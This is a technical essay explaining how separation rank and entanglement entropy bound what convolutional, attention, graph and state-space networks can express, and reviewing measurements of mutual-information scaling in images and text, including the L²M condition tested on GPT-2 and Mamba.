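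Take f = (1 + x₁x₃)(1 + x₂x₄). Across the cut {1, 3} | {2, 4} it is already a single product, so its separation rank is 1. Across {1, 2} | {3, 4} we have to expand it:

f = 1·1 + x₁·x₃ + x₂·x₄ + x₁x₂·x₃x₄

The functions 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂ are linearly independent, and so are the functions they are paired with on the other side, so the sum can't be written with fewer terms and the rank is 4.

Like the Schmidt rank, the separation rank ignores how large the terms are. For example, f has rank 4 across {1, 2} | {3, 4} whether its four inputs are 0 or 1 or are −1 or 1, but its entropy differs. If the inputs are 0 or 1, the entropy is 0.29 bits. If they are −1 or 1, f equals 4 when x₁ = x₃ and x₂ = x₄ and is zero otherwise. This is the array of two Bell pairs, and its entropy is 2 bits, the maximum. A limit on a network's separation rank therefore sets an upper bound on the entropy of its function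 but doesn't determine it.

### Convolutional arithmetic circuits

Convolutional networks, the standard design for images through the 2010s, apply the same weights at every location and then merge neighbouring locations in steps called pooling. Cohen and Shashua (2016), in *Inductive Bias of Deep Convolutional Networks through Pooling Geometry*, asked which cuts of an image such a network can handle with a high separation rank. They proved their results for a variant called the convolutional arithmetic circuit, in which merging means multiplying:

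1. Divide the image into N patches and compute M features of each.
2. At each location, form r₀ weighted sums of the features. These are called channels.
3. Multiply the locations in each pooling window together, channel by channel.
4. Repeat the sums and products, with r₁, r₂ and so on channels, until one location is left.
5. Output a weighted sum of the last channels.

A 32 × 32 colour image with a 5 × 5 patch around every pixel has N = 1,024 patches of 75 numbers each. Multiplying everything out gives the coefficient array that Levine and colleagues analyse, which has 2^1024 entries even with only two features per patch.

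The function f above shows why the order of pooling matters. Let the features of each input be 1 and x. If the first windows join input 1 with 3 and input 2 with 4, the two channels contain 1 and x₁x₃ in one window, and 1 and x₂x₄ in the other. Adding the channels gives 1 + x₁x₃ and 1 + x₂x₄, and the last multiplication gives f with a single channel. If the first windows join 1 with 2 and 3 with 4 instead, the last multiplication can give only one product g(x₁, x₂)h(x₃, x₄) per channel. The rank of f across the cut between these pairs is 4, so the circuit needs at least four channels there, whatever its weights.

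Cohen and Shashua proved that a deep circuit of moderate size can reach exponentially high separation ranks across some cuts but only polynomial or linear ones across others, depending on its pooling windows. Square windows of neighbouring locations, the usual choice, allow high ranks across interleaved cuts such as a checkerboard, which separate many neighbours from each other. The ranks are lower across cuts that divide the image into a few large areas. Square windows therefore suit photographs, where nearby pixels depend on each other most. Windows that join each location to its mirror image allow higher ranks across the cut between the left and right halves, which could suit symmetric objects.

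### The minimal-cut bound

Levine and colleagues obtained such results by rewriting the circuit as a tensor network, a graph in which each node is an array and each link is an index shared by two arrays and summed over. A matrix product state is a chain-shaped tensor network. The arithmetic circuit forms a tree with the patches as its leaves, and the bond dimension of each link is the number of channels in that layer. The pooling nodes have entries of 1 where all indices agree and 0 elsewhere, so pooling multiplies values only within the same channel.

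To bound the rank across a cut between patches A and patches B:

1. Remove links from the tree until no path connects a leaf in A to a leaf in B.
2. Multiply the bond dimensions of the removed links, and call the result W.
3. Sum over all the indices on A's side. This leaves a matrix with one row per configuration of A and W columns.
4. Do the same on B's side, which leaves a matrix with W rows.
5. The coefficient matrix is the product of these two, so its rank is at most W.

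Any set of links that separates A from B gives a valid bound, and the set with the smallest W gives the tightest one. In a matrix product state, one link is enough to separate A from B, so the bound reduces to the usual one, that the rank is at most D.

Suppose the patches lie on a line and each window joins two neighbours, so that there are L = log₂ N rounds of pooling. For the cut between the left and right halves, the smallest W is

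min( r_{L−1}, r_{L−2}, r_{L−3}², r_{L−4}⁴, …, r₀^{N/4}, M^{N/2} )

because one can cut the tree near the top, where a single link joins each half to the rest, or further down, where there are more links. For the alternating cut, every window at the bottom contains one patch from each side. One has to remove a link in all N/2 of them, which gives

min( r₀, M )^{N/2}

With 64 patches, ten features and ten channels everywhere, the rank across the middle is at most 10, or 3.3 bits of entropy. Across the alternating cut it can reach 10³², or 106 bits. (Levine and colleagues print r₀^{N/4} for the alternating cut. That cannot be right for windows of two, since f has rank 4 with N = 4 and r₀ = 2. The growth is exponential either way.)

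They also proved that the circuit attains the bound for almost all weights if every channel number is a power of the same integer. They drew as many non-overlapping paths as possible from A to B and chose weights that copy an index along each path, so that the coefficient matrix contains an identity matrix of size W. The rank can fall below W only where certain polynomials in the weights are zero, so one such example proves that the rank reaches W for all weights outside a set of zero volume. For other channel numbers the theorem gives a weaker guarantee, so Levine and colleagues tested 360 combinations of the channel numbers 2, 3, 5, 7, 11 and 13 in a tree with 16 leaves, across all 6,435 cuts into equal halves. The rank fell short of the bound in 1,300 of these 2.3 million cases, never by more than 10%.

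The same argument explains one advantage of depth. A shallow circuit has one hidden layer and multiplies all locations together in a single pooling node. If that node has k channels, the circuit's rank across any cut is at most k, so it would need at least 10³² channels to match the deep circuit's rank of 10³². For arithmetic circuits this advantage is "complete", meaning that almost every function a deep circuit can compute requires an exponentially large shallow circuit. *Analysis and Design of Convolutional Networks via Hierarchical Tensor Decompositions* reports that the advantage is incomplete for convolutional networks with ReLU.

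### Where to put the channels

The bound can guide the choice of layer widths. If the two sides of a cut form stretches of length ξ, the links that limit the rank are in the first ⌈log₂ ξ⌉ or so layers, and adding channels higher up doesn't change the rank. A designer who expects dependence over short distances should therefore widen the early layers. For dependence between opposite ends of the image, a narrow layer near the top is a bottleneck, so the extra channels should go there.

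Levine and colleagues tested this on ordinary networks with ReLU and max pooling, which keeps the largest number in each window. They placed handwritten digits from the standard MNIST collection at random positions on a black background of 64 × 64 pixels. The digits were shrunk to 8 × 8 pixels for the local task and enlarged to 32 × 32 for the global task. One network's six hidden layers had 4r, 4r, 2r, 2r, r and r channels, and the other's had the reverse order. Both networks had 31r² + 50r weights. The network with wide early layers did better on the small digits, and the one with wide late layers did better on the large digits. The gap narrowed as r grew.

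The bound predicts this result, but it also follows from simpler reasoning. Three rounds of 2 × 2 pooling shrink an 8 × 8 digit to one or a few locations, so the earlier layers have to do most of the recognition. The experiment didn't measure the separation rank or entropy of any trained network, so it can't show that insufficient rank caused the errors.

The circuits in the theorem also differ from common practice because their windows never overlap. Levine and colleagues point out that physicists consider a plain tree inferior to another tensor network, the multiscale entanglement renormalization ansatz (MERA), which mixes neighbouring windows before merging them. They suggest that overlapping convolution windows may play a similar role.

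### Self-attention and graphs

Separation rank can be defined for any function and any cut of its inputs, so researchers have since applied it to other architectures. In *Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention*, Levine, Wies and colleagues (2020) studied attention layers without ReLU and without rescaling the attention coefficients. Each layer then multiplies a query, a key and a value, all linear in the layer's input, so its output is a cubic polynomial in that input. Stacking L layers gives a polynomial of degree up to 3^L, and a higher degree allows more terms that mix inputs from both sides of a cut.

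"Limits to Depth Efficiencies of Self-Attention" (2020) found that depth raises the attainable separation rank much faster than width does, but only up to a threshold depth that grows with the logarithm of the width. Beyond that threshold, extra layers and extra width help about equally. Experiments on networks with 6 to 48 layers showed a transition of this kind, and the paper projected that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, was too deep for its size. The experiments compared how well language models of different shapes predict text, so they test the paper's advice about depth and width but do not measure separation rank.

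In a graph neural network, each vertex repeatedly updates its vector using its neighbours' vectors. In *On the Ability of Graph Neural Networks to Model Interactions Between Vertices*, Razin, Verbin and Cohen (2022) showed that, for certain graph networks with multiplicative updates, the attainable separation rank between two groups of vertices depends mainly on the number of walks that start at the boundary between them. That number depends on how many neighbours each vertex has as well as on the size of the boundary. If each vertex has ten neighbours, 1,000 three-step walks start at each boundary vertex, compared with eight on a long chain. They used the result to choose which edges to delete from a graph while losing as little interaction as possible, and reported better accuracy than with other deletion methods.

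### Does classifying images require little entanglement?

Bounds on what a network can express matter only if we know what its task requires. Zhang argued that image classification requires a network to express little dependence between parts of the image. Let F(s) be 1 if the image s shows a cat and 0 otherwise. Suppose the pixels are divided into regions A and B, and F is written as a table with a row for each way of filling A and a column for each way of filling B. Zhang assumes that if a filling of A can be completed to show a cat, the fillings of B that complete it depend only on a strip of A, r pixels wide, along the boundary. Fillings of A that can be completed and that agree on the strip therefore have identical rows. If the boundary is ℓ pixels long, there are at most 2^(rℓ) different non-zero rows, so the entropy is at most rℓ bits. With r fixed, this is an area law for the labelling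 function, not for the mutual information between parts of the images.

In Zhang's examples, the entropy follows a volume law if the images labelled 1 are chosen at random. It follows an area law if an image is labelled 1 when all its lines form closed loops, because one can check for loose ends locally.

Real objects don't quite satisfy the assumption. If the label requires exactly one cat, a cat deep inside A rules out another in B, whatever the strip looks like. Small violations of this kind loosen the bound only slightly. If the interior of A matters only through k yes-or-no facts, there are at most 2^(rℓ+k) different rows, and the limit rises by k bits. Whether k and r are small for real classification problems is an empirical question. Zhang estimated that r is small for MNIST but made no measurements.

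High entanglement entropy doesn't necessarily make a function hard to compute. Let F be 1 when the right half of an image is the mirror image of the left, and 0 otherwise. Its entropy across the middle is one bit for every pixel in a half, which is a volume law, yet a short program can compute it. An arithmetic circuit with two channels can also compute it if its first windows join each pixel to its reflection, because F is a product of separate checks on each pair. The difficulty depends on how well the order in which the network combines its inputs matches the function.

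For real convolutional networks, Zhang uses an analogy with MERA to estimate that the entropy per unit of boundary grows like n log D, where D is the number of channels and n is the number of convolution layers between pooling steps. This is a scaling argument rather than a proof, but it implies that a network with n = 3 would need only the cube root of the channels that one with n = 1 needs for the same entropy, for instance 16 instead of 4,096.

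### A condition on the data

Zhang's table gives every possible image the same weight, including the vast majority that look like noise and that no classifier will ever see. Alexander, De La Vega and colleagues (2023), in *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?*, instead build the array from the data. They encode each of N features as a short vector, use labels y of +1 and −1, and average over all examples:

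𝒟 = average of y · x⁽¹⁾ ⊗ x⁽²⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ x⁽ᴺ⁾

Their network is a binary tree like the one above, with a bond dimension of R on every inner link. Its output is the inner product of the tree's array 𝒲 with x⁽¹⁾ ⊗ … ⊗ x⁽ᴺ⁾, and the sign of the output is the predicted label. They train it with the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − y × output), and keep the inputs and 𝒲 small enough that the output never exceeds 1 in absolute value. The average loss is then exactly 1 − ⟨𝒟, 𝒲⟩. The best 𝒲 of a given length is the one closest in direction to 𝒟, so learning the task amounts to approximating the data tensor 𝒟.

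A canonical partition separates the features below one link of the tree from all the others. With eight features, these partitions split off 1–4, 5–8, 1–2, 3–4, 5–6, 7–8 or any single feature. Only one link crosses each partition, so the entropy of 𝒲 across it is at most ln R nats. An array close to 𝒲 must have a similar entropy, so the tree can fit an array well only if the array's entropy is low across every canonical partition. Conversely, if the entropy is low enough, the array's singular values fall off so quickly that keeping only the largest R at every canonical partition still gives a good approximation in the form of the tree.

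Alexander and colleagues summarise this as "if and only if", but the two thresholds are very far apart. Let ε be the distance between 𝒟 and the best 𝒲 after scaling both to length 1. If some canonical partition has an entropy above

ln R + 2ε ln d + 2√(2ε)

where d is the smaller dimension of the matrix at that cut, the distance exceeds ε. If every canonical partition has an entropy below

ε² ln R / (8N − 12)

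the distance is at most ε. Take 2,048 features of two numbers each, R = 1,000 and ε = 0.1. At the middle cut, the first threshold is about 150 nats and the second about 0.000004. Anything in between satisfies neither condition. Alexander and colleagues acknowledge that the second threshold has to approach zero as ε does. They can raise it to the order of ln R if the singular values after the R-th are known to be small, which is a stronger requirement than low entropy.

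The theorem concerns the average over the whole population, but Alexander and colleagues show that a large enough training set gives nearly the same array. The number of examples required is proportional to 1/‖𝒟‖², and ‖𝒟‖ can be tiny. If two typical examples have an inner product of 0.99 on each of 2,048 features, the product of all 2,048 inner products is about 10⁻⁹. If ‖𝒟‖² is about that small, the guarantee requires over two trillion examples for ε = 0.1 at 95% confidence.

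### Rearranging the features

Alexander and colleagues tested three ordinary networks on recordings of spoken commands: a convolutional network, a recurrent network called S4, and a transformer whose attention reaches only nearby positions. They swapped the positions of randomly chosen pairs of features in the recordings. With more swaps, the average entropy of the data tensor across canonical partitions rose and the accuracy of all three networks fell.

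They then tried to reverse the damage. The ideal method would split the features into two equal halves with the least entropy between them, then split each half the same way, down to single features. Finding the best split would take too much computation, so they replaced the entropy with the sum of the absolute correlations between features on opposite sides. This turns each split into a well-studied graph problem with good approximate solutions. The table gives test accuracies in percent on the spoken commands. IGTD is an earlier rearrangement method designed for convolutional networks.

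| Network | Original order | Random order | Rearranged by correlation | Rearranged by IGTD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 59.8 | 5.5 | 18.0 | 5.7 |
| S4 | 69.6 | 9.4 | 30.1 | 12.8 |
| Local attention | 48.1 | 7.8 | 12.9 | 7.0 |

The method recovered 23%, 34% and 13% of the lost accuracy. Alexander and colleagues suspect that the rest depends on properties outside their theory, such as a sound keeping its meaning when it occurs slightly later. Random swaps destroy that property along with the low entropy, so we can't tell from the shuffling experiment which of the two changes lowered the accuracy.

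Accuracy also rose on tables of data whose columns have no natural order. The convolutional network improved from 82.5% to 91.2% on a data set of DNA sequences, and the local attention network improved from 60.9% to 78.0% on one of handwritten digits. XGBoost, a decision-tree method that ignores column order, still did better than all three networks on every table tested, with 96% and 91% on these two.

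These gains are useful, but they are weak evidence that entanglement explains them. The algorithm never computes an entropy. It places correlated features close together, which someone might try with a convolutional network for other reasons, and it accounts only for dependence between pairs. Alexander and colleagues show empirically that the sum of correlations tracks the entropy on their data, and they leave a theoretical justification to future work.

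### Networks that classify without fitting the data tensor

In *Entanglement and Tensor Networks for Supervised Image Classification* (2020), Martyn and colleagues had already found a result that fits poorly with the idea that data must have low entanglement. They asked which state a tensor network learns when it classifies MNIST digits. A natural candidate is a sum of product states, one for each training image of a given digit. Alexander and colleagues construct their data tensor in the same way, apart from the signs for the labels, and compute its entropy with an algorithm from Martyn and colleagues' paper.

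Each image is a product state and has no entanglement, but a sum of many images can have a lot. A sum of m product states has a Schmidt rank of at most m, and it has m nearly equal singular values if the images differ clearly on both sides of the cut. With about 6,000 training images per digit, the entropy could be as high as 12.6 bits, which would require a bond dimension of about 6,000. Martyn and colleagues found that this candidate state is too entangled for their tensor network to represent, yet the network still classifies the digits, so it must have learned something else.

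They also trained models that allow entanglement only within small blocks of pixels, and these fitted the training set almost perfectly. The output of such a model is a product of one function per block, so its entropy is zero across any cut that runs between blocks. If the factors are positive, comparing two digits' products is the same as comparing the sums of their logarithms, so each block adds its own evidence for each digit. The fit shows that separating these training images by digit requires no long-range entanglement, though it does not establish how well such a model classifies new images.

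Alexander and colleagues' theorem is compatible with this because it concerns distance to the data tensor, while classification requires only the correct sign. Suppose that the first pixel of an image gives its label, and that ten other pixels on the left are random and reappear unchanged on the right. The data tensor then has 10 bits of entropy across the middle. Every product state is at least 1.39 away from it, where a distance of 1.41 means no overlap. Yet a function that reads only the first pixel is a product, and it classifies every image correctly. The entropy of the data tensor includes all regularities in the images, including those that don't help distinguish the classes.

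The theorem's "accurate prediction" therefore means a low value of a particular loss, in a setting where a closer match to 𝒟 always lowers that loss. Low entanglement in the data tensor is not necessary for a classifier to have a low error rate.

### From bounds to hidden features

Knowing the separation rank of a trained arithmetic circuit across every cut would tell us little about training, because almost all choices of weights give the maximum rank, including the random weights from which training starts. The entropy can change during training, but the minimal-cut bound gives only an upper limit on it.

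If the two sides of a cut in an arithmetic circuit meet in a single multiplication, the circuit must have at least as many channels at that point as the rank. The rank does not determine what those channels compute, because the sum g₁h₁ + … + g_Rh_R stays the same if we apply any invertible matrix to the g's and undo it in the h's, as with word embeddings. For f with inputs of −1 and 1, the four channels on the left could hold 1, x₁, x₂ and x₁x₂. They could also hold four detectors, each active for one combination of x₁ and x₂. The function is the same in both cases, but x₁ and x₂ each have their own channel only in the first.

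In networks with ReLU, even the number of channels no longer follows from the rank. Let the left side send the single number x₁ + 2x₂ and the right side send x₃ + 2x₄, and let u be the difference between them. Then

f = 4 · ReLU(1 − |u|)

for inputs of −1 and 1, and a ReLU network can compute |u| as ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). One number from each side is enough for a function of rank 4. With n inputs on each side and weights of 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, one number from each side is enough for rank 2ⁿ, provided that the network stores it precisely. To find out whether a trained network uses separate inputs, detectors for combinations or a packed code like this one, one has to examine its activations.

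## Do images and text obey an area law?

No theorem guarantees an area law for photographs or prose, so researchers have to measure how much information the parts of an image or text share. The result affects the choice of model, because a model can reproduce a data set only if it can produce at least as much mutual information across every cut as the data contain. A tensor network with n links of bond dimension D across a cut can produce at most n log D.

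Two groups independently made such measurements in early 2021. Lu and colleagues studied both images and text, and Convy, Huggins and colleagues studied images in *Mutual Information Scaling for Tensor Network Machine Learning*.

### What an area law predicts for each cut

Text is a line of words, so a cut between left and right has one boundary point wherever it falls. A horizontal cut through an image is as long as the image is wide, at whatever height it is made. The boundary grows with the region only for a region such as a central square.

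| Region | Mutual information under an area law | Under a volume law |
|---|---|---|
| First L words of a text | Constant | Grows like L |
| Top L rows of an image | Constant | Grows like L |
| Central square of side L | Grows like L | Grows like L² |

In a finite text, the mutual information between the two sides of a cut is zero when either side is empty, so the curve rises from zero and returns to it as the cut moves from one end to the other. Under an area law, the curve has a flat stretch in between. If every word depends equally on every other, the curve is an arch with no flat part, proportional to L(L_max − L), where L_max is the total length.

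One can also keep the cut in the middle and lengthen the whole text. An area law again predicts a constant, so any steady growth violates it.

### Estimating mutual information from samples

Mutual information depends on probabilities, and nobody knows the probability of a given image. Counting how often each image occurs doesn't work, because there are 2^784 possible black-and-white images of 28 × 28 pixels and MNIST contains only 70,000 examples. All the studies therefore use estimators.

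The k-nearest-neighbour method (kNN) treats each sample as a point in space. If a point's k nearest neighbours lie within a small volume, the probability density there is likely high. The method becomes less accurate as the number of dimensions rises. The implementation that Lu and colleagues used also adds an unknown factor to the result, which depends on k and the number of samples. They rescaled the curves to remove this factor, so only their shapes are meaningful.

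Mutual information neural estimation (MINE) trains a network T to tell true pairs, such as the top and bottom of one image, from shuffled pairs, which combine halves of different images. For any T,

I(A:B) ≥ average of T over true pairs − ln(average of e^T over shuffled pairs)

so a network that gives a higher value gives a better estimate. Lu and colleagues got higher values from convolutional networks than from simpler ones. But the inequality holds for exact averages, and a finite sample may not come close to them. If the two halves share I nats, a shuffled pair that looks like a true one turns up only about once in e^I tries. At 100 nats, no data set would contain one.

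For images, Lu and colleagues added a third method. An autoregressive network predicts each pixel from the pixels before it in reading order, and its average surprise over the top rows estimates their entropy. The bottom rows need a second network that reads backwards. The mutual information is then

I(A:B) = S₁(A) + S₂(B) − ½(S₁(AB) + S₂(AB))

where the subscripts refer to the two networks. This is a difference between large numbers, so small errors in the entropies matter. The two networks gave nearly equal entropies for the whole image, which is reassuring. The method doesn't work for a central square, because the pixels of a square do not come first in reading order.

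Convy and colleagues built an estimator based on logistic regression and tested it on Gaussian distributions they designed to follow different scaling patterns.

### Images

Lu and colleagues examined MNIST digits, Fashion-MNIST pictures of clothing, and small colour photographs of animals and vehicles from CIFAR-10. They first shifted each image by a random amount because the edges of many images are nearly featureless.

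For the shifted digits, both cuts matched an area law. The mutual information between top and bottom had a flat stretch in the middle, and the mutual information between a central square and its surroundings grew linearly while the square was small. For clothing and photographs, the mutual information for the central square again grew linearly, but the curve for top and bottom never flattened. Lu and colleagues concluded that more realistic images may exceed an area law, but described these results as less conclusive.

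The missing flat stretch is weak evidence against an area law in larger photographs. A flat stretch can appear only when both sides of the cut are larger than the distance over which pixels depend on each other. In a picture 28 or 32 pixels high, a single shirt or horse fills most of the frame, so neither side is ever that large.

The shifts also complicate the result for digits. Both halves of a shifted image carry information about the size of the shift, which adds to their mutual information. The increase would be at most 9.6 bits for 784 possible positions, but it occurs wherever the cut falls, so it could help produce a flat curve.

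Earlier measurements disagreed. Lu and colleagues list a 2017 study by Cheng, Chen and Wang that found no clear area law in MNIST, and work by Martyn and colleagues that pointed to faster growth. Convy and colleagues found clear evidence of an area law for a central square in Tiny Images, a large collection of small photographs, but not in MNIST. Lu and colleagues attribute this difference to the blank edges around the digits. Their own curves for unshifted digits also lack a flat stretch, which supports this explanation. Whether MNIST obeys an area law therefore depends on how the images are prepared.

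Both groups suggest that images may suit projected entangled pair states (PEPS), which arrange small tensors in a two-dimensional grid rather than a chain. The number of links crossing the boundary of a square region grows with the region's perimeter, as an area law requires. However, mutual information gives only a lower limit on the entanglement a tensor network needs, so data that obey an area law may still need a large bond dimension. Computing exact probabilities from a PEPS is also intractable in the worst case.

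### Text and Hilberg's conjecture

In 1990, Wolfgang Hilberg proposed that the entropy of a text of length L grows like L^β, with β below 1. This is a bold claim, because it means that the average entropy per character falls towards zero as the text gets longer. A weaker version, the relaxed Hilberg conjecture, applies the power law only to the mutual information between the two halves of a text. It allows the entropy to have an additional term proportional to length:

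H(L) = hL + A·L^β

Here h is the entropy that each new character adds in the long run, however much text precedes it. The mutual information between the halves is 2H(L/2) − H(L), so the terms with h cancel and leave

I = A(2^(1−β) − 1)L^β

Doubling the length of the text increases this by 41% if β is 0.5 and by 93% if β is 0.95, which is close to the 100% increase under a volume law.

Lu and colleagues used WikiText-2, a set of 600 Wikipedia articles with about two million tokens. They represented each word by 50 numbers that reflect its meaning and moved the cut along stretches of up to 200 words. The mutual information initially grew like L^0.82, and the whole curve lay close to the arch for words that all depend equally on one another. They concluded that matrix product states are unsuitable for long texts.

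The exponent of 0.82 does not show that text falls short of a volume law. Lu and colleagues fitted it to cuts within the first fifth of the text. Over this range, even the arch, which describes a volume law, bends enough to give a fitted exponent of about 0.9.

Chen, Mayné i Comas and colleagues (2025) raise a more serious objection in *L²M*. Lu's group estimated that the first 50 words of a stretch share more information with the next 50 words than with the next 150. This is impossible, since the 150 words include the 50, and adding words can never reduce the shared information. Chen and colleagues attribute the error to a bias that depends on the number of dimensions. At 50 numbers per word, a stretch of 200 words is a point in 10,000 dimensions, and the kNN estimate used about 10,000 samples. Because of this bias, the heights of curves for different lengths can't be compared. The bias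 also casts doubt on the exponent, because the number of dimensions on each side changes as the cut moves.

### Using a language model as the estimator

Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by using a large language model, which assigns a probability to each token given the preceding ones. If X is the first part of a text and Y the rest, they estimate

I(X:Y) ≈ average of [ log q(Y given X) − log q(Y) ]

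where q is the model's probability. In other words, they measure how much better the model predicts the second part after reading the first.

The estimate would be exact if q were the true distribution of text. Otherwise it can be too high or too low, because each of the two terms has its own error. One error arises because the models treat any input as the beginning of a document, whereas Y often begins in the middle of a sentence. Chen and colleagues corrected the probabilities of Y's first two tokens with counts of token pairs. They also used a second estimator, vCLUB, which avoids q(Y) by comparing how well the model predicts Y from the beginning of its own text and from the beginnings of other texts.

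They applied both methods to Wikipedia and to PG19, a collection of books published before 1919, using Meta's LLaMA 3.1 405B. The mutual information between equal halves followed a clear power law over thousands of tokens. For unequal cuts, the fitted exponents ranged from about 0.6 to 0.83. Two other models, LLaMA 3.1 70B and DeepSeek V3, gave lower values for long texts but still pointed to a power law.

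| Estimate | Method | Length of text | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hilberg (1990) | Early entropy data | Up to 100 characters | About 0.5 |
| Dębowski (2015) | Compression | Millions of tokens | About 0.95 |
| Lu and colleagues | kNN and MINE | Up to 200 words | 0.82 |
| Chen and colleagues | Language model | Thousands of tokens | About 0.6 to 0.83 (unequal cuts) |

Chen and colleagues think the compression estimate is too high. A compression program learns the regularities of a text as it runs, so if it compresses two halves separately, it has to learn them twice, and the method counts the extra length as shared information. They think their own exponents are too low, because a model is less able to make full use of a long context than a short one, so it misses more of the mutual information in long texts.

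Memorisation might bias the estimates upwards. If LLaMA saw these books and articles in training, it may recall the second half rather than predict it. Part of this error cancels, because the model could also recognise the text from the second half alone.

These uncertainties cast more doubt on the exact exponent than on the failure of the area law, since an area law would mean an exponent of zero. The fits for unequal cuts all give roughly 500 nats for 1,000 tokens. A matrix product state would need a bond dimension of more than 10^200 to reproduce that.

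### Decay with distance and growth with length

Earlier researchers studied long-range dependence in language mainly through two-point mutual information, the information shared by two single tokens a distance d apart. Chen and colleagues use two examples to show that this measure can be a poor guide to the bipartite mutual information between whole stretches of text.

In their simplest example, every token in a sequence is the same, and the repeated token is equally likely to be any of M possible ones. Any two tokens share log M of information, however far apart they are. With a vocabulary of 50,000, that is 15.6 bits at every distance, which looks like extremely strong long-range dependence by the two-point measure. But the two halves of the sequence also share only log M, whatever their length. The sequence therefore obeys an area law, and remembering the latest token is enough to predict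 the rest.

The other example consists of two families of Gaussian distributions with the same two-point decay between the ends of the sequence but different bipartite growth. Both start with four variables whose pairwise correlations are all −1/4. Each step makes the sequence four times as long by mixing four inputs at each old position to produce four neighbouring positions in the new sequence. In one family, three of the inputs come from independent copies of the old sequence and one is fresh noise. In the other, one input comes from the old sequence and three are noise. A small adjustment then links each group of four to the next.

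The mixing takes place within groups of four that lie entirely on one side of the middle, so it does not change the bipartite mutual information across the middle. With three independent copies, this information triples whenever the length quadruples, so it grows like L^0.79 (log 3/log 4 ≈ 0.79). With one copy, each quadrupling adds only the roughly fixed amount that the adjustment contributes at the cut, so the information grows like log L.

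By contrast, the correlation between the two ends of the sequence shrinks by a factor of 5/16 at each step in both families. The three copies contribute to this correlation with different signs, so two contributions cancel and one remains. Their contributions to the mutual information across the middle can't cancel this way.

### Does language resemble a critical system?

Lin and Tegmark argued in 2017 that language resembles a physical system at a critical point, because the dependence between two symbols in a text, like that between two parts of such a system, falls off as a power of the distance between them. Chen and colleagues confirm this power-law decay for tokens in PG19 and Wikipedia.

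The resemblance does not extend to whole stretches of text. In a one-dimensional critical system, the mutual information between two halves grows logarithmically, so doubling the length typically adds only a fraction of a bit. In the fits for books and Wikipedia, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds about 300 nats. Lu and colleagues object to Lin and Tegmark's tree-shaped model of language for the same reason, since by Lu and colleagues' analysis it also gives logarithmic growth.

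Slow decay with distance and fast growth of mutual information can occur together, as in Wolf and colleagues' model of randomly paired sites. Lu and colleagues use a classical version of this model, with words in place of qubits. If the probability that a word's partner is at distance x falls like 1/x^α, with α between 1 and 2, the mutual information grows like L^(2−α). An α of 1.18 gives the exponent of 0.82 that they measured.

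The power-law decay that Lin and Tegmark emphasised is therefore real, but it doesn't make language critical in the physicist's sense. The measurements cover only a limited range of lengths, though, and Lu and colleagues point out that the growth might change beyond the distance at which correlations between single words disappear.

The abstract of a 2026 American Physical Society talk, *Mutual Information Scaling Law for Long-Context Language Modeling*, uses the power-law growth to make a stronger claim, that correlations among many tokens cannot be broken down into interactions between pairs. The growth alone does not show this, because mutual information also grows as a power of length in Lu's toy model, which contains only pairwise dependence. A Gaussian distribution, too, is determined by the means, variances and pairwise correlations of its variables. These examples show only that the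 rate of decay with distance does not adequately summarize the pairwise dependence.

### How much a model must remember

A language model that reads a text from left to right has to carry forward information about what it has read. Chen and colleagues use the term "history state" for the smallest set of numbers that does this. In a transformer, the history state consists of the keys and values of all earlier tokens. In a recurrent network or a state space model, it is a fixed-size vector that the model updates after each token.

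The size of the history state limits the bipartite mutual information of the text that the model can generate. Let X be the first half of the text, Y the second half and Z the history state just before the last token of X. If the model stores each number with b bits, the argument has three steps:

1. The model's predictions for Y depend on X only through Z and the last token. Processing cannot create information, so I(X:Y) is at most the information that Z and the last token together share with Y.
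2. Nothing can share more information than it contains, so this is at most the entropy of Z plus the entropy of the last token.
3. The entropy of Z is at most b bits per number, and the entropy of a token from a vocabulary of M is at most log₂ M.

Together these give

I(X:Y) ≤ b·dim(Z) + log₂ M

where dim(Z) is the number of entries in Z. If the mutual information of real text grows like L^β and the model is to match it at every length, then dim(Z) has to grow at least as fast as L^β. Chen and colleagues call this the L²M condition, short for long-context language modelling.

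They also prove the bound for real-valued states under other assumptions, for example that small changes in the state cause only small changes in the entropy of the predictions. Some such assumption is necessary because a single number with unlimited precision could store any amount of information.

A transformer meets the condition automatically because it stores new keys and values for every token, so its history state grows in proportion to L. However, its computation grows with the square of the length. State space models, recurrent networks and linear attention (a less compute-intensive form of attention that merges all keys and values into one array) have a history state of fixed size, so they would have to become larger as texts become longer to meet the condition.

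### GPT-2 and Mamba

Chen and colleagues tested this prediction by training transformers with the design of OpenAI's GPT-2 language model, and the state space models Mamba and Mamba2. They began with the Gaussian family that grows like a power of L, because its exact probabilities are known. Each token combined 64 independent copies of the distribution, and the sequences had up to 4,096 tokens.

The GPT-2 models' error, measured as the relative entropy between the true and predicted distributions, stayed about the same at all sequence lengths and positions. Mamba performed similarly on sequences of 256 tokens. On longer sequences, the smaller Mamba and Mamba2 models did worse than GPT-2, and only much larger ones came close to it at 4,096 tokens.

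They then trained GPT-2 and Mamba models on stretches of 4,096 tokens from PG19. The table gives the average loss in nats per token, and lower is better.

| Model | Parameters | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 125 million | 2.977 |
| Mamba | 130 million | 3.111 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 355 million | 2.771 |
| Mamba | 370 million | 2.875 |
| Mamba | 790 million | 2.766 |

The smallest GPT-2 and the smallest Mamba predicted early tokens about equally well, but GPT-2 predicted later ones better. GPT-2 Medium started out worse than the largest Mamba but caught up at later positions, with less than half as many parameters. Chen and colleagues caution that this doesn't make Mamba the worse design, since a large Mamba can take less computation to run than a small transformer.

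The results agree with the condition, but the bound cannot explain them. At 4,096 tokens, the fits for unequal cuts imply roughly 2,000 bits of mutual information. The smallest Mamba's state contains about 590,000 numbers (24 layers with 1,536 channels each and 16 numbers per channel). Even if each number held only one useful bit, the state could hold nearly 300 times the required information. The smallest Mamba must therefore fall short for another reason. It may use its state inefficiently, or training may not get it to store the details that matter later. This is less of a problem for a transformer, because it can look back at earlier tokens when they become relevant. The larger Mamba models have both larger states and more parameters, so comparing model sizes doesn't separate the two effects.

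### What the condition leaves open about encoding

Chen and colleagues describe their condition as necessary but not sufficient. A history state can be large enough and still contain the wrong information. A transformer satisfies the condition by storing keys and values for every token, even if it uses few of them.

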